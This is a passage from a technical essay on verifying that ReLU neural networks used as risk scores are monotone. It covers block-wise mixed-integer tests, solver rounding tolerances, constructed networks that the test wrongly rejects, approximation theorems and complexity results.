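For the exceptions, the program's minimum can be too low but never too high, because every combination that really occurs satisfies the inequalities. The check is therefore sound for every block but complete only for blocks in general position.

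When a single block produces a false alarm of this kind, an arbitrarily small shift in the biases of the neurons at the shared crease can make the reported combination occur and the violation real. In the example, changing 2ReLU(−x) to 2ReLU(0.01 − x) leaves both neurons on between 0 and 0.01, where the function falls with slope −1. A lender might reasonably prefer to reject such a network anyway.

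Some shared creases are also deliberate. The padding for networks with an odd number of layers creates them, because it uses one neuron to compute y and another to compute −y. This causes no false alarm. If an input has positive weight w in y, the program minimises w(z₁ + z₂), which can't be negative. It may report 0 instead of w, but the block still passes.

The edge of the box needs similar care. On the unit square we could have written the maximum more simply as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂), but then the second neuron's weighted sum has a lower bound of exactly zero. At x₂ = 0 the inequalities allow z₂ = 0, and with z₁ = 1 the reported slope in x₂ is −1. The formula has that slope only for negative x₂, outside the box. To avoid this we have to set z_i = 1 whenever l_i is zero or more, not just when it is positive, and z_i = 0 whenever u_i is zero or less. Jordan and Dimakis avoid the problem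 by stating their theorem for open sets, which have no edge.

Checking the solver's answer can catch these errors. The exact verifier in *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* extends the program of Liu and colleagues to whole networks. It moves each counterexample into the interior of its linear region, where ordinary automatic differentiation gives the same negative slope. In the example above, no linear region has that negative slope, so this step would show that the alarm was false.

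### Rounding errors

Solvers normally calculate with rounded numbers, so they have to allow for small errors. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, the solver by default accepts a solution that violates a constraint by up to 10⁻⁶, and treats a variable as a whole number if it is within 10⁻⁵ of the nearest whole number.

These allowances matter more when l_i and u_i are large. If z_i is 0.00001, the solver treats it as 0, but the first inequality still allows the weighted sum to reach 0.00001 times u_i. Gurobi gives an example with a coefficient of a million, in which a quantity that should be zero can reach 9.999. Lowering the coefficient to a thousand reduces this to about 0.01. Tight boxes therefore limit these numerical errors, as well as ruling out slopes at values that never occur.

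Accepting slightly invalid solutions can only lower the reported minimum, so it can cause a false rejection but not a false certificate. The greater danger is that rounding makes a lower bound too high, or that the solver discards a branch it should have kept. *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (2024) checked the decisions of another solver, SCIP, in exact arithmetic. The overwhelming majority were correct, but SCIP sometimes accepted a slightly invalid solution and discarded branches because of it. In the block test, that error cannot cause a false certificate, because the solver discards those branches only when their slopes are no lower than the one it has accepted.

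A reviewer of the paper by Liu and colleagues complained that it didn't state the solver's error tolerance, but rounding probably didn't change any of their verdicts. At first, training always left the lowest slope slightly below zero, so they added a small margin to the penalty. Over ten runs on each of four datasets, the lowest slope they then reported was 0.003, which is 3,000 times Gurobi's default tolerance for constraints.

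*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) introduced a mode that gives a stricter guarantee by solving MILPs with rational data without any numerical tolerance. It can also produce a certificate of the branch-and-bound process. A network's stored weights are rational numbers, so the block test can use this mode. The resulting proof applies to the network as a mathematical function, but a computer running the network still rounds its sums.

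### Smooth activations

The program relies on the slope of a ReLU being either 0 or 1. For a smooth activation function σ, each neuron contributes a_i w_{i,ℓ} σ′(w_i^⊤x + b_i) to the slope, and σ′ can take a range of values. Liu and colleagues extend the method by bounding σ′ with step functions. They divide the number line into intervals and find the lowest and highest values of σ′ on each. Binary variables record which interval the neuron's weighted sum falls into. The program then uses the lowest value of σ′ on that interval if a_i w_{i,ℓ} is positive and the highest if it is negative.

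The minimum is then a lower bound on the true slope, so a non-negative result still certifies the block. But the method is no longer complete. Take the activation tanh on the interval from 0 to 1, where its derivative falls from 1 to 0.42. If two neurons have the same weighted sum and the products 1 and −1, their true contributions cancel, but the program computes 0.42 − 1 = −0.58. Intervals a tenth as wide reduce the error to less than 0.08 but require about ten times as many binary variables. Narrow enough intervals will certify a network whose lowest slope is well above zero, but may never certify one whose slope touches zero.

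### The time it took in 2020

Liu and colleagues timed the check for two-layer networks on COMPAS. With 100 hidden neurons, it took less than 4 seconds on average across three networks trained from different random seeds. They ran Gurobi 9.0.1 on a machine with 48 processor cores and 192 GB of memory. Going through 8 × 10¹⁵ regions at a billion per second would take three months, which shows how much branch and bound can skip.

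The measurement covers only three networks on one dataset, so we can learn little from it about how much the time varies. Solvers and processors have also changed since 2020. In the worst case, each additional binary variable can double the number of branches, so the time for 200 neurons could be far more than twice the time for 100. Liu and colleagues considered an exact solution impractical with around 1,000 binary variables.

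Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) still write in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* that complete verifiers using mixed-integer programming scale poorly with the number of neurons. But they cite a 2017 study for this and didn't time the two-layer check themselves.

### How many programs a deep network needs

A two-layer risk score has one output, so the COMPAS check needs only four programs, one for each monotone feature. A block inside a deeper network needs one program for each pair of a monotone input and a monotone output.

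Suppose a COMPAS network has three hidden layers with 200, 20 and 200 neurons. The first block takes the 13 features through 200 hidden neurons to 20 interface neurons, and the second takes those 20 through another 200 hidden neurons to the risk score. If half of the interface neurons are monotone, the count is as follows:

| Block | Monotone inputs | Monotone outputs | Programs | Binary variables in each |
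|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 4 | 10 | 40 | up to 200 |
| Second | 10 | 1 | 10 | up to 200 |

The free interface neurons need no programs because the cut connections already keep them independent of the monotone features. The cut also shrinks the first block's programs, since every hidden neuron that feeds a free neuron has a product of zero and drops out of them. If half of the first 200 hidden neurons feed free neurons, each of the 40 programs has at most 100 binary variables.

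The width of the interface has a large effect on the total. With 200 interface neurons instead of 20, half of them monotone, the first block would need 400 programs and the second 100. The programs for one block differ only in their objectives, so we compute the bounds l_i and u_i only once. They are also independent, so they can run in parallel. Fifty programs with at most 200 binary variables each may well be manageable, whereas a program for the whole network would have to cover all 420 hidden neurons at once.

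## Constructed examples of monotone networks that the block test rejects

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the block test can reject a monotone network, but they give no example. The four made-up networks below show different ways this can happen. Each has two blocks and a single input, a monotone feature x between 0 and 1.

| Network | First block | Second block | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
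| Reversed signs | h = 1 − x | y = 1 − h | y = x |
| Cancellation | h₁ = x − 2ReLU(x − ½), h₂ = 2ReLU(x − ½) | y = h₁ + h₂ | y = x |
| Unreachable inputs | h₁ = h₂ = x | y = h₁ + h₂ − 2ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − ¼) | y = 2x |
| Hidden fall | h = 2ReLU(x − ½) − x/2 | y = h | y = ReLU(3x/2 − 1) |

Where x or h appears outside a ReLU, a hidden neuron that is always active passes it through the block. The ReLU between the blocks affects only the hidden fall network, because the values it receives in the other three networks are never negative.

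### Reversed signs

Both blocks have a slope of −1 everywhere, so both fail the test. The whole network rises because reversing the order twice restores it.

The repair is the same one that we use for a decreasing input feature. We label the interface neuron as decreasing, then require the first block to lower it as x rises and the second block to lower y as h rises. For a network with many interface neurons, let S be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron labelled as increasing and a −1 for each one labelled as decreasing. Two diagonal matrices can trade places in a product, and S times itself is the identity, so

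$$J_2 D_1 J_1 = (J_2 S)\, D_1\, (S J_1).$$

If SJ₁ and J₂S have no negative entries, neither does the slope matrix of the whole network. The relabelled test is therefore sound.

The labels change the test's conditions without changing the network. Negating the weights on both sides of the interface neuron would change the network, because it replaces the neuron's ReLU(h) with −ReLU(−h), as in the four-layer networks of Sartor and colleagues.

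Work on dynamical systems finds the labels using a graph. Each variable is a point, and variables that affect each other are joined by a connection marked with the sign of its slope. According to *Monotone and near-monotone network structure (part II)*, a system is monotone under some choice of labels exactly when this graph has no negative loops. *Noise Tradeoffs, Stationary Information Flow, and Structural Balance in Unit-Birth Networks* (2026) states the condition as an even number of negative connections in every loop, ignoring direction. It adds that in a connected graph the labels are unique, except that we can flip all of them at once.

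The block test already requires the monotone features and the output to be labelled as increasing, so we can treat them as one point in the graph. This fixes the label of every interface neuron connected to them. With ten monotone interface neurons, we don't have to try all 1,024 labellings. We do need to know whether each slope is never negative or never positive, so where the lowest slope is negative, we have to solve a second program to find the highest. For the COMPAS network in the previous section, this would raise the number of programs from 50 to at most 100.

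### Cancellation

Relabelling fails if a feature reaches the output along two routes with opposite signs. The simplest case is h₁ = 2x, h₂ = x and y = h₁ − h₂. This network is monotone, since y = x. Both interface neurons rise with x, but y rises with h₁ and falls with h₂. The loop through them has one negative connection, so no choice of labels works.

In the cancellation network from the table, even a single connection has no fixed sign. The neuron h₁ rises until x = ½ and then falls. Neither label suits it, as the slope matrices show. For x below ½,

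$$J_2J_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = 1,$$

and for x above ½,

$$J_2J_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = -1 + 2 = 1.$$

The only negative entry is the −1 in the first block, and the rise in h₂ outweighs its effect. But the block test rejects the network because it checks each matrix separately for negative entries, without accounting for how the second block adds the two neurons together.

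A more accurate box wouldn't help either, because the failing block is the first one. Its box is the network's own input range, so every point in it is a possible input.

We could rewrite the network so that both blocks are monotone. If an interface neuron carried the sum h₁ + h₂ instead of h₁, it would equal x, and the second block could pass it on. But we have to look at both blocks to know that this is the right sum to carry. To certify the network as it stands, we need a test that covers both blocks together.

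Even a test of the whole network can go wrong at x = ½, where the hidden neuron ReLU(x − ½) and the ReLU after h₂ both have input 0. A program for the whole network could count the hidden neuron as on and the ReLU after h₂ as off, so nothing would offset the −1. This is the chain-rule failure that *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* rules out for networks in general position. Adding 1 to h₂ and subtracting it again from y prevents both inputs from being 0 at the same x.

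The size of a block's negative slope doesn't tell us how close the whole network is to a violation. Take

$$h_1 = x - 100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12) + 50, \qquad h_2 = 100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2 - 50 .$$

The 50 keeps h₁ positive. The lowest slope in the first block is now −99, but y still equals x.

### Unreachable inputs

In this network the first block passes the test and sends the same value x to both interface neurons. The second block's box is still the whole unit square. The block fails where h₁ exceeds h₂ by more than ¼, since its hidden neuron is on there and the slope in h₁ is 1 − 2 = −1. This region covers 28 per cent of the square, but no input to the network reaches it, because h₁ and h₂ are always equal.

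One repair is to bound combinations of neurons as well as single neurons. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the sums and differences of pairs. In our example we need only the difference h₁ − h₂. If both interface neurons take their value from the same hidden neuron, its weight in the difference is 1 − 1 = 0, so the difference is always 0. We then add h₁ − h₂ = 0 to the program for the second block. With this constraint, the weighted sum of that block's hidden neuron is −¼ everywhere, so the neuron must be off and the lowest slope in h₁ is 1.

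Twenty interface neurons form 190 pairs, and bounding the sum and difference of each pair from above and below takes 760 bounds. *Quadratic Characterizations* solves a separate optimisation problem for each bound and notes that more detailed descriptions take more computation. Starting with the pairs that appear together in a failed program would probably make sense.

Another repair is to use a zonotope instead of a box. A zonotope is the set of points reachable from a centre by moving a limited amount along each of several directions. One direction can move several neurons at once, so a zonotope can represent neurons that vary together. For h₁ = h₂ = x, the centre (½, ½) and the single direction (½, ½) give exactly the diagonal of the square. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains that zonotopes capture linear maps exactly but need an approximation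 for a ReLU that can be either on or off. Each such neuron adds a new direction to represent the error.

Those errors can cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose two hidden neurons both compute ReLU(x − ½), and each feeds its own interface neuron. On this range, ReLU(x − ½) lies between (x − ½)/2 and (x − ½)/2 + ¼. In the zonotope, each neuron's value varies independently within this band, so the two values can differ by up to ¼. In a box they could differ by up to ½, and the true difference is 0. The second block from our example would barely pass the test on this zonotope, because its hidden neuron turns on only when the difference exceeds ¼. With a threshold of 0.2, it would fail again.

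Both repairs keep the test sound. Zonotopes and sets defined by linear inequalities are convex, so the straight line between any two of their points stays inside, just as in a box. The chain-rule proof doesn't need convexity, because at any input x it uses the second block's slopes only at the values that x produces. It's enough for those slopes to be non-negative.

### Hidden fall

The first block of this network starts at 0, falls to −¼ at x = ½, and then rises to ½ at x = 1. Its slope is −½ over the first half of the range, so it fails the test. But its output stays below zero until x = ⅔, and the ReLU between the blocks turns negative values into 0, so the second block receives 0 up to x = ⅔ and a rising value after that.

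The matrix D₁ in the chain rule already accounts for this, so only the slopes of interface neurons that are on have to be non-negative. The block test is stricter than the proof requires because it checks J₁ without D₁.

To repair the test, we look for negative slopes only where the interface neuron's value is at least zero. The solver then needs the value of the block as well as its slope. The program that Liu and colleagues use to check a single record already contains the necessary constraints. For each hidden neuron it adds one ordinary variable v_i, which the inequalities

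$$v_i \ge 0,\quad v_i \ge w_i^\top x + b_i,\quad v_i \le u_i z_i,\quad v_i \le w_i^\top x + b_i - l_i(1-z_i)$$

force to equal the neuron's output. The number of binary variables stays the same, so the repaired program may not be much harder to solve.

Our example would still fail, but only because of the point x = 0. The block's output there is exactly 0, which satisfies the new condition, and the slope is −½. Requiring the output to be strictly greater than 0 would exclude this point, but solvers can't handle that strict condition. Subtracting 0.01 from h makes the output negative at x = 0, and the network then passes.

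Some cases don't need a solver. If h = −x, the interface neuron decreases everywhere but is never positive, so it always passes 0 to the next block. Interval arithmetic gives it an upper bound of 0, and the test can skip any interface neuron whose upper bound is zero or less.

This repair works only between blocks. No ReLU follows the last block, so if that block's output falls along a path that the network's inputs can produce, the network's output falls too.

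### What a failed test means

A negative slope in one block doesn't show that the whole network violates monotonicity. If the second block of the cancellation network is changed to y = h₁ + h₂/4, the network is no longer monotone, because its slope above x = ½ is −1 + 2/4 = −½. The test gives the same result for both networks, because the first block is unchanged, with a lowest slope of −1, and the second block is still monotone.

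To tell the two apart, we have to test the solver's candidate on the whole network. When the first block fails, the solver returns an x from the network's own input range, such as x = ¾. We move x off any crease and compute the whole network's slope there, which is 1 for the original network and −½ for the changed one. The slope of −½ proves a violation, and raising x slightly gives the second input of a violating pair. The slope of 1 only rules out a violation near x = ¾, so there could still be one elsewhere.

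A failure in a later block is harder to follow up, because the solver returns interface values and there may be no input that produces them. For the network with unreachable inputs, it might return h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. To try this candidate, we would need an x that produces it, and none exists. Even when a candidate does have such an x, the effects of other interface neurons may cancel the fall.

Verification researchers often deal with false alarms like these. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) and *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) replace a network with a smaller one, chosen so that if the smaller one is safe, the original is too. A counterexample for the smaller network may not hold for the original, so they run the original on it. If the original behaves correctly, they refine the smaller network and check again. The 2019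 paper compares the values inside the two networks to decide which merged neurons to separate.

After a false alarm, the block test could likewise try new labels, add bounds on pairs of neurons, or ignore decreases that the next ReLU removes. Liu and colleagues instead retrain after any failure, even though the network may already be monotone. They don't report how often that was the case.

### Missed networks and missing functions

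The four example networks compute x, 2x or ReLU(3x/2 − 1), and a single monotone block with one hidden neuron can compute each of these functions. So the test's rejection of these networks doesn't show that networks with monotone blocks are unable to represent some monotone functions.

Requiring non-negative weights throughout a ReLU network does exclude functions, such as the maximum that Bakaev and colleagues studied. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) uses convexity to prove that these networks cannot even approximate every monotone function of one input. For example, let f(x) be the smaller of 2x and 1. It equals 0, 1 and 1 at x = 0, ½ and 1. A convex function g can be no higher at ½ than the average of its values at 0 and 1. If g is within ε of f at all three points, then

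$$1 - \varepsilon \le g(\tfrac12) \le \tfrac12\big(g(0)+g(1)\big) \le \tfrac12 + \varepsilon,$$

so ε is at least ¼, however large the network. But one monotone block computes f exactly, as 2ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − ½).

The approximation theorem that Liu and colleagues cite does not establish whether monotone blocks themselves exclude any functions, because it puts no condition on the slopes. For example, a two-layer network with 200 hidden neurons can compute a zigzag line that follows y = x, alternating between slopes of 3 and −1 every 0.005. The line never differs from x by more than 0.01, yet it falls on half of the interval. Shorter pieces bring it as close to x as we like, but it still falls on half of the interval.

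### Approximating a function together with its slopes

To get a monotone approximation, we must control the slopes as well as the values. With one input this is easy, because we can join points on the graph of a monotone function with straight lines, none of which slopes downward. With two or more inputs, joining points on a grid usually produces creases that stop inside the box. Each hidden neuron in a two-layer network makes a crease that runs all the way across the box, so we need a different construction.

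*Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) proves the kind of theorem we need. If a function has continuous slopes on a closed, bounded set, a ReLU network with one hidden layer can approximate both the function and its slopes as closely as we like. The proof starts from an older result by Hornik, which establishes this for sums of smooth S-shaped curves that each vary in only one direction. It then replaces each curve with short straight pieces joining points on it, using one ReLU for each bend between pieces. By the mean value theorem, each piece has the same slope as the curve somewhere along it, so the slopes are close everywhere if the pieces are short enough.

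The slopes need to be close everywhere, not just on average, because a small average error could still allow a steep fall in a small region. *Optimal Approximation of Zonoids and Uniform Approximation by Shallow Neural Networks* (Siegel, 2023) states a bound on the largest error anywhere away from the creases.

With either theorem, we can show that one monotone block can approximate any continuous monotone function f on the unit box with an error of at most ε, for any ε > 0.

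1. Extend f beyond the box by giving each outside point the value at the nearest point of the box. Then smooth the function by averaging it over small shifts of the input. Each shifted copy is monotone, so their average is too, and with small enough shifts it stays within ε/3 of f.
2. Add ηx_ℓ for each monotone feature ℓ, where η is a small positive number. With k monotone features this changes the function by at most kη, so we choose η = ε/(3k). Every slope in a monotone feature is now at least η.
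3. Approximate the result with a two-layer ReLU network whose values are within ε/3 and whose slopes are off by less than η.

The network's slopes in the monotone features are then all positive, and its values are within ε of f. For a function with four monotone features and an allowed error of 0.03, the network's slopes must be accurate to within η = 0.0025. In this argument, f can depend on the other features in any continuous way, but Sartor and colleagues' result on four-layer networks with non-positive weights is for functions that are monotone in every input.

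A stack of any number of monotone blocks can also approximate every continuous monotone function, provided the first block is wide enough. The later blocks can pass the first block's output on unchanged, with a constant added to keep it positive and subtracted at the end.

How wide it has to be is less encouraging. For n hidden neurons and d inputs, Siegel's bound on the slope error is a constant times

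$$n^{-\frac12-\frac1{2d}} .$$

With 13 inputs, as in COMPAS, halving the bound takes about 3.6 times as many neurons. The constant depends on the dimension and on the function, and it can be very large if f changes sharply and we smooth f only a little. So we can't use the theorem to determine whether 100 or 200 hidden neurons are enough for a particular risk score.

### Exact copies

A single block may approximate a function that it can't compute exactly. For example, no single block can exactly compute the largest of x₁, x₂ and ½ on the unit square, which could be a risk score that follows the worse of two warning signs but never drops below ½. This function has a crease along x₁ = x₂ only where both inputs are above ½. A hidden neuron that produced this crease would bend the function by the same amount along the whole line, and no other neuron in the block could undo the bend on only part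 of it.

Two monotone blocks can compute max(x₁, x₂, ½). The first computes h = max(x₁, x₂), as in the earlier sections, and the second computes ReLU(h − ½) + ½.

In fact, for every monotone ReLU network there is a stack of monotone blocks that computes exactly the same function on the box. The construction uses the maxima and minima that Sill built into his networks. Let ℓ₁, …, ℓ_m be the linear functions that make up the pieces of the network's function f. Their slopes in the monotone features can't be negative, because f is monotone on each piece. For any point b in the box, take all the ℓ_i that are at least as high as f at b, and let M_b(x) be the lowest of them at x. Then

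$$f(x) = \max_b M_b(x).$$

There are only finitely many functions M_b, because there are only finitely many sets of linear pieces. When b = x, every ℓ_i in the set is at least f(x) at x, and one of them equals f(x), so M_x(x) = f(x). We still have to show that no other M_b exceeds f at x, which requires an ℓ_i with ℓ_i(b) ≥ f(b) and ℓ_i(x) ≤ f(x).

To find this piece, we can follow f along the segment from x to b and subtract the linear function that equals f at both ends. The difference starts and ends at zero. If it doesn't fall at the start, the piece at x works, because extending it in a straight line to b leaves it at or above zero there. If it doesn't fall at the end, the piece at b works, because extending it back to x leaves it at or below zero there. Otherwise the difference is below zero just after x and above zero just before b, so it crosses zero upwards in between. The piece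 at that crossing is below f at x and above f at b.

The first block of the copy computes all the ℓ_i, with a constant added to keep them positive. Later blocks then take minima and maxima of two values at a time:

$$\max(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b), \qquad \min(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a).$$

When a and b are non-negative, both are monotone, and the exact check from the previous section certifies them. The last block removes the constant. Therefore, for every monotone ReLU network that the block test rejects, there is another network that computes exactly the same function and that the test certifies.

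But the copy may be far too large to use, because the construction may need a separate linear function for many of the regions into which the network's creases divide the box. Exact copies can be much shallower if their blocks don't have to be monotone. *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* (2026) noted that nobody knew of a continuous piecewise linear function that needed more than two hidden layers. A few months later, *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (2026) proved that two are always enough to copy a ReLU network exactly. This doesn't settle how deep a certifiable copy has to be, since its blocks must be monotone.

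Liu and colleagues trained their deep networks with only 20 interface neurons and 40 to 200 neurons in each of the other hidden layers. At these sizes, requiring each block to be monotone may well exclude functions that an unrestricted network of the same size could compute.

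## Complexity results and tests that look across blocks

Liu and colleagues accepted these losses because they thought a deep network had too many paths for anyone to check it in one piece. But the number of paths matters only for one way of writing the program, and another program from 2020 avoids it.

### One variable for every path

In a two-layer block, the slope is linear in the binary variables. In a deeper network, it contains products of them, because a path counts only if every neuron on it is on. With three hidden layers, the slope in input ℓ is

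$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_\ell} = \sum_{i,j,k} a_k\, W^{(3)}_{kj}\, W^{(2)}_{ji}\, W^{(1)}_{i\ell}\; z^{(1)}_i z^{(2)}_j z^{(3)}_k .$$

A MILP can't contain products of variables. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced each product with a new binary variable p and added the constraints

$$p \le z^{(1)}_i,\quad p \le z^{(2)}_j,\quad p \le z^{(3)}_k,\quad p \ge z^{(1)}_i + z^{(2)}_j + z^{(3)}_k - 2 .$$

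If all three neurons are on, the last inequality forces p to 1. If any of them is off, one of the other inequalities forces p to 0. This takes one new variable per path, and three hidden layers of 20 neurons have 20³ = 8,000 paths. The paper gives the number of binary variables as "more than 800", probably an error for "more than 8,000". It predicts that solvers will fail within an hour. A network with hidden layers of 200, 20 and 200 neurons, the largest size in the 2020 experiments, has 800,000 paths.

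The new variables can be continuous instead of binary, though. If p can take any value from 0 to 1, the same inequalities still force it to 0 or 1 once the three z's are whole numbers, so the solver has to branch on only the 60 neuron variables. The program still has 8,000 continuous variables and 32,000 extra inequalities, so each relaxation takes longer to solve.

### Backpropagation as a program

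Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a network's slopes, starts from the output weights and works back one layer at a time, adding up the contributions at each neuron, so it doesn't need to list the paths. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, by Jordan and Dimakis, turns this calculation into a MILP called LipMIP. It computes the Lipschitz constant, which is the most the output can change per unit of change in the input. The same constraints describe the slope with respect to each input, so we can minimise that slope instead.

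For each hidden neuron, let s be the slope of the network's output with respect to the value leaving the neuron, and t the slope with respect to the weighted sum entering it. A neuron that is on passes the slope back unchanged and a neuron that is off blocks it, so t = zs. In the last hidden layer, s is just an output weight. In earlier layers it is a weighted sum of the t's from the next layer, so zs is a product of two variables. If s always lies between L and U, four inequalities replace the product:

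$$t \le Uz,\qquad t \ge Lz,\qquad t \le s - L(1-z),\qquad t \ge s - U(1-z).$$

If z = 0, the first two force t to be 0. If z = 1, the last two force t to equal s.

For three hidden layers of 20 neurons, this gives 60 binary variables. The program also needs 80 continuous variables besides the inputs, 40 for the values leaving the first two hidden layers and 40 for the slopes t in those layers. Its size therefore grows with the number of neurons instead of the number of paths. The network with 200, 20 and 200 neurons needs 420 binary variables.

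Jordan and Dimakis solved networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons exactly, in 69 seconds on average, although Liu and colleagues had expected networks of this size to be too large for a solver. Those networks classified handwritten digits as ones or sevens, and the input region was only a small box around one image, which probably fixed whether many neurons were on or off in advance. But a second group of networks, with ten inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 neurons, took 39 seconds on average over the whole unit cube, so networks of that size did not need to be split into blocks.

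LipMIP's running time rises steeply with network size. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, ran it on networks with 16 inputs and two hidden layers. With 32 neurons in each layer, it finished in 16 seconds. With 64, it had not finished after 1,000 seconds, and its bound was still 103. Their own approximate method gave a bound of 16.3 on the same network in 14 seconds.

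The deep networks in the 2020 experiments had between 100 and 420 hidden neurons. Even the smallest falls between the sizes that LipMIP solved and the size at which it ran out of time. All of them would have been small enough under Liu and colleagues' own rule of thumb, which is that around 1,000 binary variables is impractical.

These timings may overstate how hard it is to certify monotonicity. To find a Lipschitz constant, the solver has to close the gap between its bounds, whereas a monotonicity check can stop once the lower bound on the slope reaches zero. The exact verifier in *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* already checks whole networks for monotonicity.

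### Why no encoding makes the problem easy

A better encoding makes the program smaller, but the problem remains hard in the worst case. Wurm proves that deciding whether a ReLU network is monotone is co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is a pair of inputs for which the output falls as the input increases. "Complete" means that we can efficiently translate every problem in co-NP into this one, so a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding monotonicity for all ReLU networks would imply P = NP. Earlier work on rules extracted from networks had already established the result for ReLU. Wurm's proof builds the network explicitly, using only ReLU neurons.

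The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes all its clauses true. An example of a clause is "a or b or not c". The network has one input for each variable.

1. For a variable a with input x_a, two neurons compute 2ReLU(x_a − ½) − 2ReLU(x_a − 1). This is 0 up to x_a = ½, rises to 1 at x_a = 1 and stays there. A mirror image of it represents "not a", so the two are never positive together.
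2. For each clause, the network adds the three relevant values and caps the sum at 1.
3. Adding up the m clauses gives a number M. If the formula can be satisfied, M reaches m. Otherwise it never exceeds m − 1. Fractional inputs don't help, because a clause has a positive value only if rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 makes it true.
4. The next neuron computes g = ReLU(M − (m − 1)). It is 0 everywhere if the formula can't be satisfied, and reaches 1 if it can.
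5. The network takes one more input t, between 0 and 1, and outputs ReLU(g − t).

If g is 0 everywhere, the output is always 0, which is monotone. If g is positive somewhere, raising t from 0 to g lowers the output from g to 0. So the network is monotone in t exactly when the formula can't be satisfied.

Cutting a network into blocks doesn't avoid this. Wurm's construction uses several hidden layers, but a single two-layer block can also encode 3-SAT. Take a formula with n variables and m clauses. For each variable, use one hidden neuron that is on when its input is above about 0.9, and another that is on when it is below about 0.1. For each clause, use a neuron that is on when its three values (x_a for "a", 1 − x_a for "not a") add up to more than about ½. Give the extra input t a weight of 0.01 in all these neurons, which barely moves the thresholds, and give each neuron an output weight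 of −100. Each one then lowers the slope in t by 1 when it is on. Finally, add a neuron that is always on and raises the slope by n + m − ½. The slope in t is

$$n + m - \tfrac12 - (\text{variables near 0 or 1}) - (\text{clause neurons that are on}).$$

This is negative only when every variable is near 0 or 1 and every clause neuron is on, which means the rounded inputs satisfy the formula. The block test therefore replaces one hard problem with several smaller ones of the same kind.

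Worst-case results like these are weak evidence of how hard a particular credit model is to check. A network built from a logical formula is very different from a trained risk score, and Gurobi took only seconds on the two-layer COMPAS networks.

Wurm also concludes that existing verifiers for output ranges can check monotonicity. We take two copies of the network, feed x to one and x′ to the other with x′ ≥ x, and ask whether f(x′) − f(x) can be negative. This doesn't require slopes, but it doubles the number of binary variables. The difference is also zero when x′ = x, so its minimum can never be above zero, and a solver's rounding errors matter more than they do for the lowest slope, which can be well above zero.

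Monotonicity is even harder to decide for networks with smooth activations such as the sigmoid. Wurm shows that it is at least as hard as deciding whether a statement about polynomial equations and inequalities is true for all real numbers. He writes that this is why monotonicity checkers either handle only piecewise linear networks or give up completeness. The smooth version of Liu and colleagues' program gives up completeness.

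### Depth against dimension

The simplest exact algorithm lists every linear piece of the network. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, describe a version that starts with the whole input space as one region. Inside a region, the weighted sums of the next hidden layer are linear functions of x, so the neurons' creases are flat and cut the region into smaller pieces. The algorithm uses a linear program to discard pieces without volume, and records the linear function that the network computes on each remaining piece. After the last hidden layer, we could check monotonicity by reading the slopes in every region that overlaps the box.

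In d dimensions, n creases make at most about nᵈ regions, and each hidden layer can multiply the count by that much again. For a network with ℓ layers, d inputs and at most n neurons per layer, the running time is about

$$n^{(\ell-1)d}$$

times a polynomial in the size of the network. Both depth and dimension appear in the exponent. Cutting a four-layer network into two blocks reduces ℓ from 4 to 2 in each, but the dimension of the second block is the number of interface neurons, not the number of input features.

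The exact formula for the largest possible number of regions shows what this means for a COMPAS network with 13 inputs and 200 neurons in both the first and the third hidden layer:

| Interface neurons | First block | Second block | Upper bound for the whole network |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 9 × 10⁴⁵ |
| 100 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 8 × 10⁵⁹ | 7 × 10⁵⁵ |

With 20 interface neurons, splitting greatly reduces the number of regions. With 100, the second block alone can have more regions than the whole network, because most of its regions lie at interface values that no input produces. Branch and bound skips nearly all regions, so its running time doesn't directly follow these counts. Still, the counts suggest that splitting helps only if the interface is narrow.

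Depth itself can make networks hard to analyse, which is a reason to split them into blocks. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a ReLU network ever has a positive output is NP-hard even with one input, if the number of layers is unlimited.

They also proved that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no algorithm can do much better than listing the regions. The exponent must grow in proportion to d when the number of layers is fixed, and in proportion to ℓ when d is fixed. The hypothesis says that 3-SAT with n variables takes time exponential in n. In October 2026, a month after the date on their paper, an OpenAI model refuted it. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The lower bounds are therefore no longer established, but the refutation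 doesn't by itself provide a faster algorithm for neural networks.

Wurm's result and the NP-hardness results do not depend on the hypothesis, and whether P equals NP is still open. Jordan and Dimakis used the hypothesis to show that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant well. But their conclusion seems to need only the weaker assumption that P and NP differ, because it rests on the difficulty of approximating the largest independent set in a graph (the largest set of points with no connections between them). Zuckerman proved in 2007 that this approximation is NP-hard.

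### Bounding the slopes of the whole network

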